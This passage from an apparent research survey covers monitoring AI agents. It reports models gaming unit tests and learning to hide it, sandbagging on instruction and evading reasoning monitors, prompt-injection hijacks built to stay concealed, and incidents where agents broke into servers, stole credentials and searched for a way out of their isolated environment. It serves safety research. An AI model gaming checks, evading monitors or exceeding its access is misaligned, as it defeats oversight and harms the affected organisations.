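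A model's reasoning can also include a suspicion that the task is a test, which matters for dormant faults. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, gives figures from an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, this suspicion appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions that OpenAI examined from real use of its coding agent, Codex.

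### Coding agents that cheated on their tests

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well a monitor caught cheating with and without access to a model's reasoning. They were training a reasoning model on coding tasks that counted as solved when the unit tests passed, and the model found ways to pass without solving them. One trick ended the program before all the tests had run, with an exit code that signals success. Another made the tests skip themselves. The monitor, a weaker model called GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cheating runs when it read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions.

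Both tricks leave evidence in the code, so a careful enough reader could have caught them without the reasoning. But the model often wrote its intention plainly, so the monitor didn't have to work out what the code was for. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, however, it eventually learned to cheat without writing about it.

Four months later, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect. They warned that it may be fragile and asked developers to consider how development decisions affect it.

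### Three ways to measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built tests of monitorability using three designs.

| Design | What the researcher sets up | What the monitor has to find |
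|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The researcher adds something to the task, such as a hint. | Whether the addition changed the model's answer |
| Process | The task has few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that needs a particular theorem. | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | A grader can establish some property of the run, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution. | Whether the run has that property |

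OpenAI summarises the results with g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of sound runs that the monitor does not flag. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25.

In the intervention design, nobody can tell from a single run whether the hint caused a correct answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of runs without a hint and in 80% with it. If the hint never turns a right answer into a wrong one, it caused half of the correct answers in the hinted runs. Suppose the monitor attributes 30% of all the correct answers in those runs to the hint. It could have caught anywhere from none to 60% (0.30 / 0.50) of the answers the hint caused, depending on how many of its attributions were right.

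*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on this kind of recall. Some studies report a figure equivalent to the upper bound, which can overstate the monitor's recall. One is *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026), whose score caps the ratio at 100%. Under this scoring, a monitor that attributed every correct answer to the hint would get 100%.

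In OpenAI's tests, monitors that can read the model's reasoning do substantially better than monitors that see only its actions, and their scores generally rise as the model writes more.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details of the tests, which used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor read only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed when the reasoning was long. It also did worse on Astra at most lengths when it read the full trace. It did better on Astra only when it read just the actions.

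Most of the drop comes from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter and more often empty, and it often left out the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, including the coding tasks with no honest solution, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long reasoning of equal length. But when the reasoning was shorter, Astra was still harder to monitor on those coding tasks. It tended to describe a cheating workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas Sol more openly described such workarounds as getting round the constraint.

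On two tests, the gap persisted even when the reasoning was long. One test adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them on independent grounds. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so the action-only monitor did better on this test. A developer who read only the reasoning would have missed those citations.

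The action-only gains on other tests are less encouraging. In one, both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI also traced some differences to disagreements between the monitor and the grader, and others to Sol's long reasoning, which confused the monitor. Monitorability scores therefore depend on the monitor and the test as well as the model.

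### Deliberate underperformance

OpenAI tested sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the models to do it. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, the instruction lowered both models' accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. On 50 programming tasks, Sol didn't underperform even when told to. OpenAI then measured how often two monitors flagged the deliberate failures. One monitor read only the reasoning and was instructed to look for sandbagging. The other, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system, read the full trace except for the instruction to underperform.

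| Test and instruction | Monitor | Recall, GPT-5.6 Sol | Recall, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, told to avoid detection | Reasoning-only, looking for sandbagging | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| WMDP, all versions of the instruction | Production monitor | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Programming, told to avoid detection | Reasoning-only, looking for sandbagging | No sandbagging to find | 0% |
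| Programming, not told to avoid detection | Production monitor | No sandbagging to find | Below 50% |
| Programming, told to avoid detection | Production monitor | No sandbagging to find | 2.1% |

OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if Astra tried to sandbag covertly. The tests show what Astra can do on request, not what it does unprompted. When the prompt only mentioned that a monitor would read the reasoning, Astra didn't hide its sandbagging in these tests.

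On WMDP, a monitor looking for sandbagging detected it in Sol's reasoning almost every time, but the production monitor missed nearly all of it. A general monitor may therefore miss a failure even if the model writes it down.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

The main objection to monitoring a model's reasoning is that the text may not describe what produced the answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about how to answer test questions. According to Exame, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up a justification for the answer and didn't mention the hint.

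Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that counting mentions is too strict a test, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named. They applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that had failed this test, and for some models more than half counted as faithful.

That argument defends the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer, but a monitor still can't detect a particular hint unless the reasoning contains some trace of it. *Learning to Be Monitored* points out that reasoning can also help a monitor when it explains the cause poorly. Suppose a refund agent writes that the amount exceeds what the eligibility check authorised, then gives a false reason for paying it anyway. The explanation is unfaithful, but the first statement is enough for the monitor to flag the run.

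### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing out any reasoning, since it only has to pick the suggested letter. But if a model can't do a long calculation without writing out the steps, a monitor can read those steps. This is the main reply to the evidence on hints.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide its reasoning from a monitor. The model had to work on a programming task while secretly solving a maths problem and hiding the answer in its code. The problems took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read the full trace looking for irrelevant maths caught it every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't disguise complex reasoning as ordinary text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

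*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critique from September 2026, objects that a task may require written reasoning even if none of that reasoning has to look suspicious. An agent planning to pay refunds to a fraudster could use its reasoning to list order numbers, add up amounts and check the refund limit, as an honest agent might. The maths test doesn't rule this out, because a maths problem is out of place in a programming task and the monitor was set up to look for one. The test is similar to planting a fault that the judge's prompt describes in advance.

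The range of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models solve competition maths problems without writing any reasoning. The length of problem that a model solves half the time rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

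Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI measures this by giving a model an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. In March 2026, the company published a research post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Six months later, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Those two figures aren't directly comparable because shorter texts are easier to control. At the same length as Astra, Sol succeeded in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI gave Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk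 in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

### Why models write less of their reasoning

A model's design may make its reasoning harder to monitor. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looping in Astra, and that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says looping had little effect on Astra's monitorability.

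The evidence from small open models is mixed. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of loops in a model with 1.4 billion parameters and told it to conceal a hint. Its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. But scores stayed fairly stable on five of the eight kinds of task, and looped models weren't systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

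Training probably matters too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models do better without written reasoning when their basic training has made them better at predicting text. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. But in the March study, one common form of reinforcement learning had reduced that control more than tenfold. OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

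Neither ability is a direct measure of evasion. Inc. Russia's account of the November study reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. It also mentions earlier OpenAI work in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. A company could therefore pay for extra computing power to make its model easier to monitor, but one that handles millions of requests has a strong incentive not to.

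### When the reasoning is missing or misleading

If the misbehaviour is an action, a monitor can check the actions when the reasoning doesn't reveal it. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that could read the actions did much better than those that read only the reasoning. Astra almost never got past a full-trace monitor designed for high recall. However, OpenAI built that monitor with little concern for false alarms, so it might raise more flags than a company could investigate. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the model that OpenAI released in November, the newer Astra is even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Monitors that also read its actions can still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts.

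Checking actions isn't the same fallback for sandbagging or for a dishonest plan that the model dropped. To detect sandbagging, evaluators need other methods, such as audits that try to draw out hidden ability. Treating very short reasoning as suspicious wouldn't work well either, because Astra often writes little or no reasoning in ordinary runs. Outside evaluators may have even less to read. OpenAI gives users summaries of Astra's reasoning, but up to 80% of these summaries were missing during AISI's long simulated cyberattacks.

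Adding the reasoning can even make a monitor worse. In a later AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra read records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only the actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. The monitor may have accepted a plausible explanation for an act it would otherwise have questioned, but OpenAI doesn't give a cause or the number of records. The two models come from the same family and may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective.

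This result supports running an action-only monitor alongside the full-trace one. If AISI had counted a run as flagged whenever either monitor flagged it, it would have missed at most 19% of these violations, but it would also have had more false alarms.

Developers can also try to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had been trained to write shorter reasoning and another had been trained against a monitor. The method should help most when the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. A dishonest plan that the model considered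 and dropped may have no effect on the output, so the reward gives the model little reason to write it down.

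## Tests on attacks the checks have not seen before

An attacker can hijack an agent that has no bad intent by planting instructions in an email, a web page or an order record, which the agent reads and treats as part of its job. A company can train a detector on recorded attacks, but later attacks may differ, and by then the company may have given its agents new tools. Whether the detector still works depends on whether it has learned how hijacked agents behave or only what the old attacks looked like.

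### How a hijacked agent passes an output check

A hijacked agent can take extra actions and still complete its original task. Suppose the refund agent reads a planted note, sends a customer's address to a stranger, then pays the correct €108 refund and tells the customer so. A reply check passes the run, and so does a state check unless it covers outgoing messages. The trace, however, contains a call that the customer's request doesn't explain.

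Security benchmarks normally count an attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's action, whatever it tells the user afterwards. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divide these successes into overt ones, where the reply reveals the action, and covert ones, where it doesn't. They examined 2,087 successful hijacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks. In about 68% of the covert cases, the agent returned to the user's task before replying, while about 71% of the overt cases ended with the attacker's action. An agent that returns to the task may still get it wrong, so these figures don't show how many hijacked runs would pass a state check.

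Some hijacks are bound to fail an output check, because the attacker only wants to stop the agent from finishing its task. These attacks account for 101 of the 2,294 hijacked AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used to test trace detectors.

### What earlier evaluations left out

Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven published evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormal agents. Depending on the evaluation, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test runs, and no evaluation varied that share. Successful hijacks are probably much rarer in a company's own records. Only four evaluations reported a measure such as AUROC, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold.

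Six of the eleven evaluations did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. The other five did so only partially, for example with abnormal runs but no normal ones. Only one evaluation, of a system called Praetor, included attackers who adapt to the detector. The team found the papers through targeted searches and may have missed some.

These gaps exist partly because few benchmarks provide suitable data. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents one of the audited detectors, points out that AgentDojo and similar benchmarks measure whether attacks succeed against a running agent, not whether a detector can recognise a hijack from the finished trace.

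### Two benchmarks and six detectors

Pinjari and Saint-Germain's *AgentDrift* (2026) supplies labelled traces for such tests. A language model wrote its 12,536 synthetic runs, which cover email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. The attacker hijacks the agent in 5,536 runs, and the attack fails in another 1,500. Of the rest, 4,000 are ordinary sound runs and 1,500 are "hard negatives", which are sound runs that resemble faulty ones.

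Abbasi and colleagues took their second set of traces from AgentDojo, where real models acted as the agent. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The team used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 sound ones, and scored 4,987 failed attacks separately. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift.

They compared six kinds of detector:

| Detector | What it reads |
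|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten general features, such as the length of the run and the number of different tools |
| Combined model | The same ten features, plus how often the agent called each tool |
| Sequence model | The same ten features, plus the order of the tool calls |
| Step-embedding model | A numerical summary of the text of each step, including what the tools returned |
| Word-frequency model | The words and word pairs in every step, including the planted text |
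| AlignmentCheck | The user's request and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools returned |

The first five learn from labelled examples. The step-embedding model follows the design of *DriftNet*, but DriftNet's code is not public, so the model's results don't measure DriftNet itself. AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, needs no training. At each step, a language model uses the prompt to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Under the released rule, one flagged step flags the whole run. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

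The attacker in this study controls what a tool returns but knows nothing about the detectors. Each detector scores a run once, after the run has ended, so a flag can lead to an investigation but comes too late to stop a payment made during the run.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The team first trained and tested the detectors on separate runs from AgentDrift. They set each trained detector's threshold so it caught 80% of the hijacked training runs, and used the released rule for AlignmentCheck. The last column gives the precision if 2% of runs are hijacked.

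| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 0.054 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 0.076 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Word-frequency model | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 1.000 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 0.054 |

The combined model has an AUROC of 0.879, but it would still raise about 12 false alarms for every real hijack it flagged. If only one run in 1,000 were hijacked, its precision would fall to 0.004.

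Precision also depends on how many of the sound runs are hard negatives. The combined model flagged 12% of the ordinary sound runs but 39% of the hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the sound runs were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A company whose customers often make odd but legitimate requests could get about three times as many false alarms as one whose customers don't.

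The word-frequency and step-embedding models both did much worse when the team moved them to the other benchmark. On these runs, the word-frequency model had no false alarms, and the step-embedding model scored 0.998 with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

### What happens when the tools are new

Abbasi and colleagues imitated an agent with new tools by hiding a growing share of the tool names at test time. The sequence model ranked first and the behaviour model last when all tools were familiar, but the order reversed when none were. The behaviour model, which never uses tool names, stayed at 0.830, while the combined model fell to 0.787 and the sequence model to 0.674. The rankings crossed when roughly half of the tool calls used a familiar tool. A team that chose the best detector for its current tools could therefore have the worst one after a large update.

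False alarms rose even more sharply, from 4.5% of sound runs when the sequence model's training data included every tool to 74% when it included none of them.

The sequence model fails because it replaces every unfamiliar tool with the same placeholder. No training run contained the placeholder, so the model never learned how to treat it. The team fixed much of the problem by randomly hiding a fifth of the tool names during training. The retrained model scored 0.794 when every tool was new, and its score on familiar tools did not drop. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools were new.

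Another test left one of AgentDrift's five domains, along with all its tools, out of training. The detectors that read text kept a high AUROC, at least 0.904 for the step-embedding model and 0.980 for the word-frequency model. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks runs, so it can stay high even when the detector's threshold no longer works. The step-embedding model's false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% in the web domain, and its recall dropped to 34.5% in banking.

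Resetting a threshold with 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain reduced the combined model's false alarms, but the sequence model then caught only 12% to 27% of hijacked runs.

The ranking may change less elsewhere. AgentDrift is an extreme case because no two of its domains share a tool, and in a similar test on AgentDojo, the combined model did not consistently rank below the behaviour model.

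### When a detector recognises the task

Tool names can also make a detector look better than it is. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors on 605 sound and 3,797 attacked runs from the RAS-Eval benchmark. In these attacks, an adversary alters what the agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, or both.

Some of the detectors received only metadata (the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the response). Others received numerical summaries of what the arguments and responses meant. Zavrak trained both kinds on some tasks and tested them on others. With the same type of neural network, the AUROC was 0.64 for metadata and 0.89 for content. An attack that makes the agent open the wrong file doesn't change the tool's name, so a detector needs the file's name to detect the attack.

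Zavrak then split the runs at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both training and test data. The metadata score rose by 25.8 points to 0.898. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector could recognise a task from its tools without learning anything general about attacks. The content score also rose, from 0.891 to 0.992, a smaller but still misleading gain.

Abbasi and colleagues found no clear loss in performance when they tested detectors on new AgentDrift tasks. This is consistent with Zavrak's findings because all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain use the same set of tools. The tool names therefore carry less information about the task, and changing the task doesn't introduce new tools.

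The best content detector, a set of decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of sound runs. At those rates, if 2% of runs were attacks, only about 21% of the runs it flagged would be attacks. On a second benchmark with shorter runs and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784.

Zavrak also broke down one content detector's recall by type of attack. The detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, 82% of those that altered only responses, and 37% of those that altered only arguments. The last figure comes from just 57 runs, but it is plausible because substituting one file path or document number changes very little of a run's text.

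All of these content scores on RAS-Eval may be somewhat too high. The attacked runs came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the sound ones came from eight, so a detector could score higher by recognising how GLM-4-Flash writes. Zavrak found no sign of this in the metadata but couldn't rule it out for the content.

### Detectors trained on one benchmark and tested on another

The hardest test for the trained detectors was on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift. The middle column below shows their AUROC in that test. For comparison, the last column shows the AUROC of the same designs after training on other AgentDojo tasks.

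| Detector | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-frequency model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing. The combined model flagged 22.4% of the sound runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The last column shows that hijacks in AgentDojo leave signs a detector can use, at least if it has already seen similar attacks.

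The problem is visible in the word-frequency model, which relied on clues unrelated to hijacking. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary, sound training runs but in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones because of how the data was generated. Removing all digits barely changed the model's score, because many other words gave the same kind of clue.

AgentDojo has a different shortcut. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of its sound ones, so a search for those phrases would score 0.998. The same phrases also appear in 94.7% of the failed attacks, so a detector that relies on them detects attempted attacks, whether or not the agent obeyed. It would also miss attacks worded differently.

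We can't tell which difference between the benchmarks hurt performance most, because the tools, tasks, attack wording, definition of a hijack and source of the traces all changed at once. The result is still a reason for caution about published scores, since a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 on one benchmark may have learned only how that benchmark's designers write.

A check that learns only from normal runs doesn't depend on known attacks. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses normal traces to infer the order in which an agent calls its tools and the conditions that connect one step to the next. It flags a run that breaks that order or those conditions. In one example, a medical agent reads about foot pain and sends the patient to the ear, nose and throat department. The calls come in a familiar order, but the department doesn't fit the complaint.

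On the team's own benchmark, the system reached F1 scores of 0.93 for a healthcare agent and 0.96 for a purchasing agent. F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. Abbasi and colleagues' audit includes this evaluation among those with no change of tools, tasks or data source, and about half of its test runs were abnormal. A new but legitimate task could violate the learned rules just as an attack does. Sahoo and colleagues' comparison of coding runs had the same weakness, giving low scores to valid fixes that took an unusual route.

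### Why AlignmentCheck transferred, and why most of its flags would be false

AlignmentCheck scored an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It was not trained on AgentDojo or AgentDrift, so it could not have learned their wording. It also never sees the tool outputs, which contain the planted text. It compares each action with the user's request, which it can do for any tool whose name and arguments are understandable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names in AgentDrift, the AUROC with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

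AlignmentCheck's results on failed attacks support this explanation. A word-frequency model trained on AgentDojo flagged 31% of these attacks, while AlignmentCheck flagged 21% with Llama and 6% with Claude, presumably because it judges what the agent did and not what it read. Abbasi and colleagues consider the explanation consistent with their results but say their design can't prove it. They also caution that Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with those attacks in mind, so the benchmark may not have been entirely new to AlignmentCheck.

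Most flags would still be false in normal use. With Llama, the released rule flagged 90.0% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of the sound ones. At a 2% attack rate, 9.6% of the flagged runs would be hijacked.

Flagging a whole run when any one step is flagged makes false alarms more likely. If a model wrongly flagged 2% of steps, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 18% of sound runs with ten steps. Requiring more than one flagged step would reduce the false alarms, but it could miss a hijack that consists of a single bad call.

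Claude did better on AgentDojo than on AgentDrift. On AgentDojo, it flagged 3.8% of sound runs, and its precision was 0.320 (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591). The 3.8% rate is based on about 15 flagged runs. On AgentDrift, Claude flagged 31% of sound runs, and its precision was 0.054.

Abbasi and colleagues preregistered a prediction that AlignmentCheck's precision would be clearly below 0.5 on both benchmarks. This held for Llama but not for Claude, whose interval on AgentDojo extends above 0.5. A company therefore can't rely on either published figure and would have to measure false alarms on its own agents' runs, with the model it plans to use.

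### Contests that require the reply to hide the attack

Contests pay people to invent new attacks instead of reusing fixed ones as benchmarks do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest with a $40,000 prize pool. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as an email, and had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action without revealing it.

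In 32 of the contest's scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked the agent's tool calls for the harmful action. A language model then scored the reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included concealment, and every score had to be above 7. Two other scenarios used only the language model, and seven used only the program, so those seven did not enforce concealment.

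The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against tool-calling agents, 3.1% against computer-use agents and 2.5% against coding agents. Participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

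The two judges' verdicts also show how often a harmful action came with a reply that passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of cases, and its reply passed in about 53% of those. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its reply passed 24% of the time and otherwise failed the concealment test or another criterion. Participants saw the reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, so they may have held back attempts with revealing replies. If they did, the true shares are lower. A passing reply also doesn't prove that the agent finished the user's task, because the rules did not generally require that.

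These rates come from a contest whose conditions favoured attackers. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked for the providers' extra safety filters to be off. In a public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract secrets by email from his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions not to obey emails. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded (Willison, 2026), whereas a success rate of 0.5% would have produced about 30 leaks. The two results are compatible, because the challenge had only one target and Claude Opus 4.5 had withstood every attack in 24 of the contest's 37 scenarios.

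A measured rate can also be too low. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mobile Probe* that when a test plants text on one fixed page, an agent that takes another route and never opens the page counts as safe. The contest avoided this by putting the text into material the agent was about to process.

An agent's resistance to old attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. A company that tested a strong agent only with attacks collected from weak ones would probably conclude that the agent was safe.

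Gray Swan (2025), which also hosted the contest above, reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts in an earlier challenge without a concealment rule. That 3.4% success rate is close to the 3.2% with the rule, but the models and scenarios were different, so the comparison doesn't show that concealment is easy. In its Dangerous Reasoning Challenge, Gray Swan asked participants to make models reason about causing harm, even if the visible text stayed benign.

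### Could a trace check have caught the concealed attacks?

In most scenarios, the contest's program found the harmful action in the agent's tool calls, so the trace contained evidence of it. But the program checked for a call specified in advance. A monitor in a real company would have to work out which calls were harmful.

The contest made this difficult by using harmful actions close to the agent's task. In one scenario, a user asks whether there are any urgent emails. The hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. AlignmentCheck checks whether an action serves a goal the user did not set, and marking messages as read could easily be part of sorting an inbox. A monitor would need the text of the message to detect that it was urgent, but AlignmentCheck doesn't receive what the tools return.

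Giving the monitor the tools' output would supply that evidence, but would also expose it to the attacker's text. Dziemian and colleagues did not test any monitors, so their work does not show whether one that reads the agent's reasoning, or signals from inside the model, would catch concealed attacks.

### Unfamiliar, adaptive and doubly normal attacks

An attack is unfamiliar if it differs from the examples a check learned from. The attacker may know nothing about the check, and a check that has learned the right thing can still catch the attack, as AlignmentCheck did on AgentDojo. An adaptive attacker knows something about the check and changes the attack until it passes. Both kinds of attack can leave a sign in the output or the trace, but a doubly normal failure leaves none in either.

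Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which participants wrote emails to get past defences and make an email assistant do something its user had not requested. The participants knew every defence and could adapt their emails to each one. The defences included text classifiers, a classifier that used signals from inside the model, and a language model acting as judge.

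| Study | Was the attack unfamiliar? | Did the attacker adapt to the check? | Was the failure doubly normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | Yes, on the second benchmark | No | No |
| Zavrak | Only the tasks were new | No | Not by design, but some cases come close |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, since the rules came from normal runs | No | No |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Yes | Yes, to the judge of the reply, but there was no trace monitor to adapt to | No |
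| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, to all the defences | No |

Abbasi and colleagues tested one change that an adaptive attacker could make. Several of their detectors relied on a superficial property of the tools' output, which the attacker partly controls. When the team altered that property in the hijacked runs, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the combined model, from 68% to zero for the sequence model and from 80% to 53% for the step-embedding model. They did not check whether the altered attacks would still hijack an agent. Even so, such large drops from a single change suggest that tests against attackers who don't adapt are a poor guide to how well detectors would catch attackers who do.

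None of the five tests set out to study doubly normal failures. *AgentDrift*, for example, defines the attacker's goal as making the agent take at least one action that serves the attacker instead of the user. Every successful hijack therefore leaves such an action in the trace, even if a monitor misses it. The fraudster who alters a purchase date would not fit this definition, because the agent only makes the refund that its user requested.

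Zavrak's attacks on tool responses come closest, because an agent can act correctly on a false answer from a tool. The detector caught 82% of them, but it had trained on false answers from the same benchmark and may have recognised how they were written. A detector can't recognise a false purchase date by its wording if it looks just like a true one, and the detectors in these studies had no independent record to check the date against.

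## Incidents in real systems and how they were found

Unlike researchers who plant a fault or run a contest, a company that runs its own agents usually doesn't know what to look for. It learns of a failure only when some sign of it reaches a person.

The fullest accounts of such failures concern OpenAI's systems in 2026. In July, agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents' traces contained. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report.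 OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two smaller cases involving a model built to work alone for long periods.

### Five cases compared

| What happened | What an output check would have shown | What the trace contained | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training, an agent told to recreate a software library broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. | A correct library, which earned the agent a reward | The break-in and the copying | OpenAI, searching old runs after the Hugging Face break-in | Not reported |
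| On June 26, agents took over an internal server that supplied software packages. | Nothing in the task results, but two new administrator accounts on the server | The attack, and messages in which agents shared commands and passwords | A network alarm, then staff investigating an outage | About a day to the alarm, nine days to the discovery of the takeover |
| From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face. | Nothing in the task results | Stolen credentials, commands run on Hugging Face's servers, and reasoning that called this out of scope | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About two days for Hugging Face to cut off access, nine for OpenAI to suspect its own agents |
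| An agent told to post its results only on Slack also published them on GitHub, a public code site. | A good result, and a forbidden public post | An hour's search for a way out of the agent's isolated environment | OpenAI, after outsiders had seen the post | "Quickly", with no figure |
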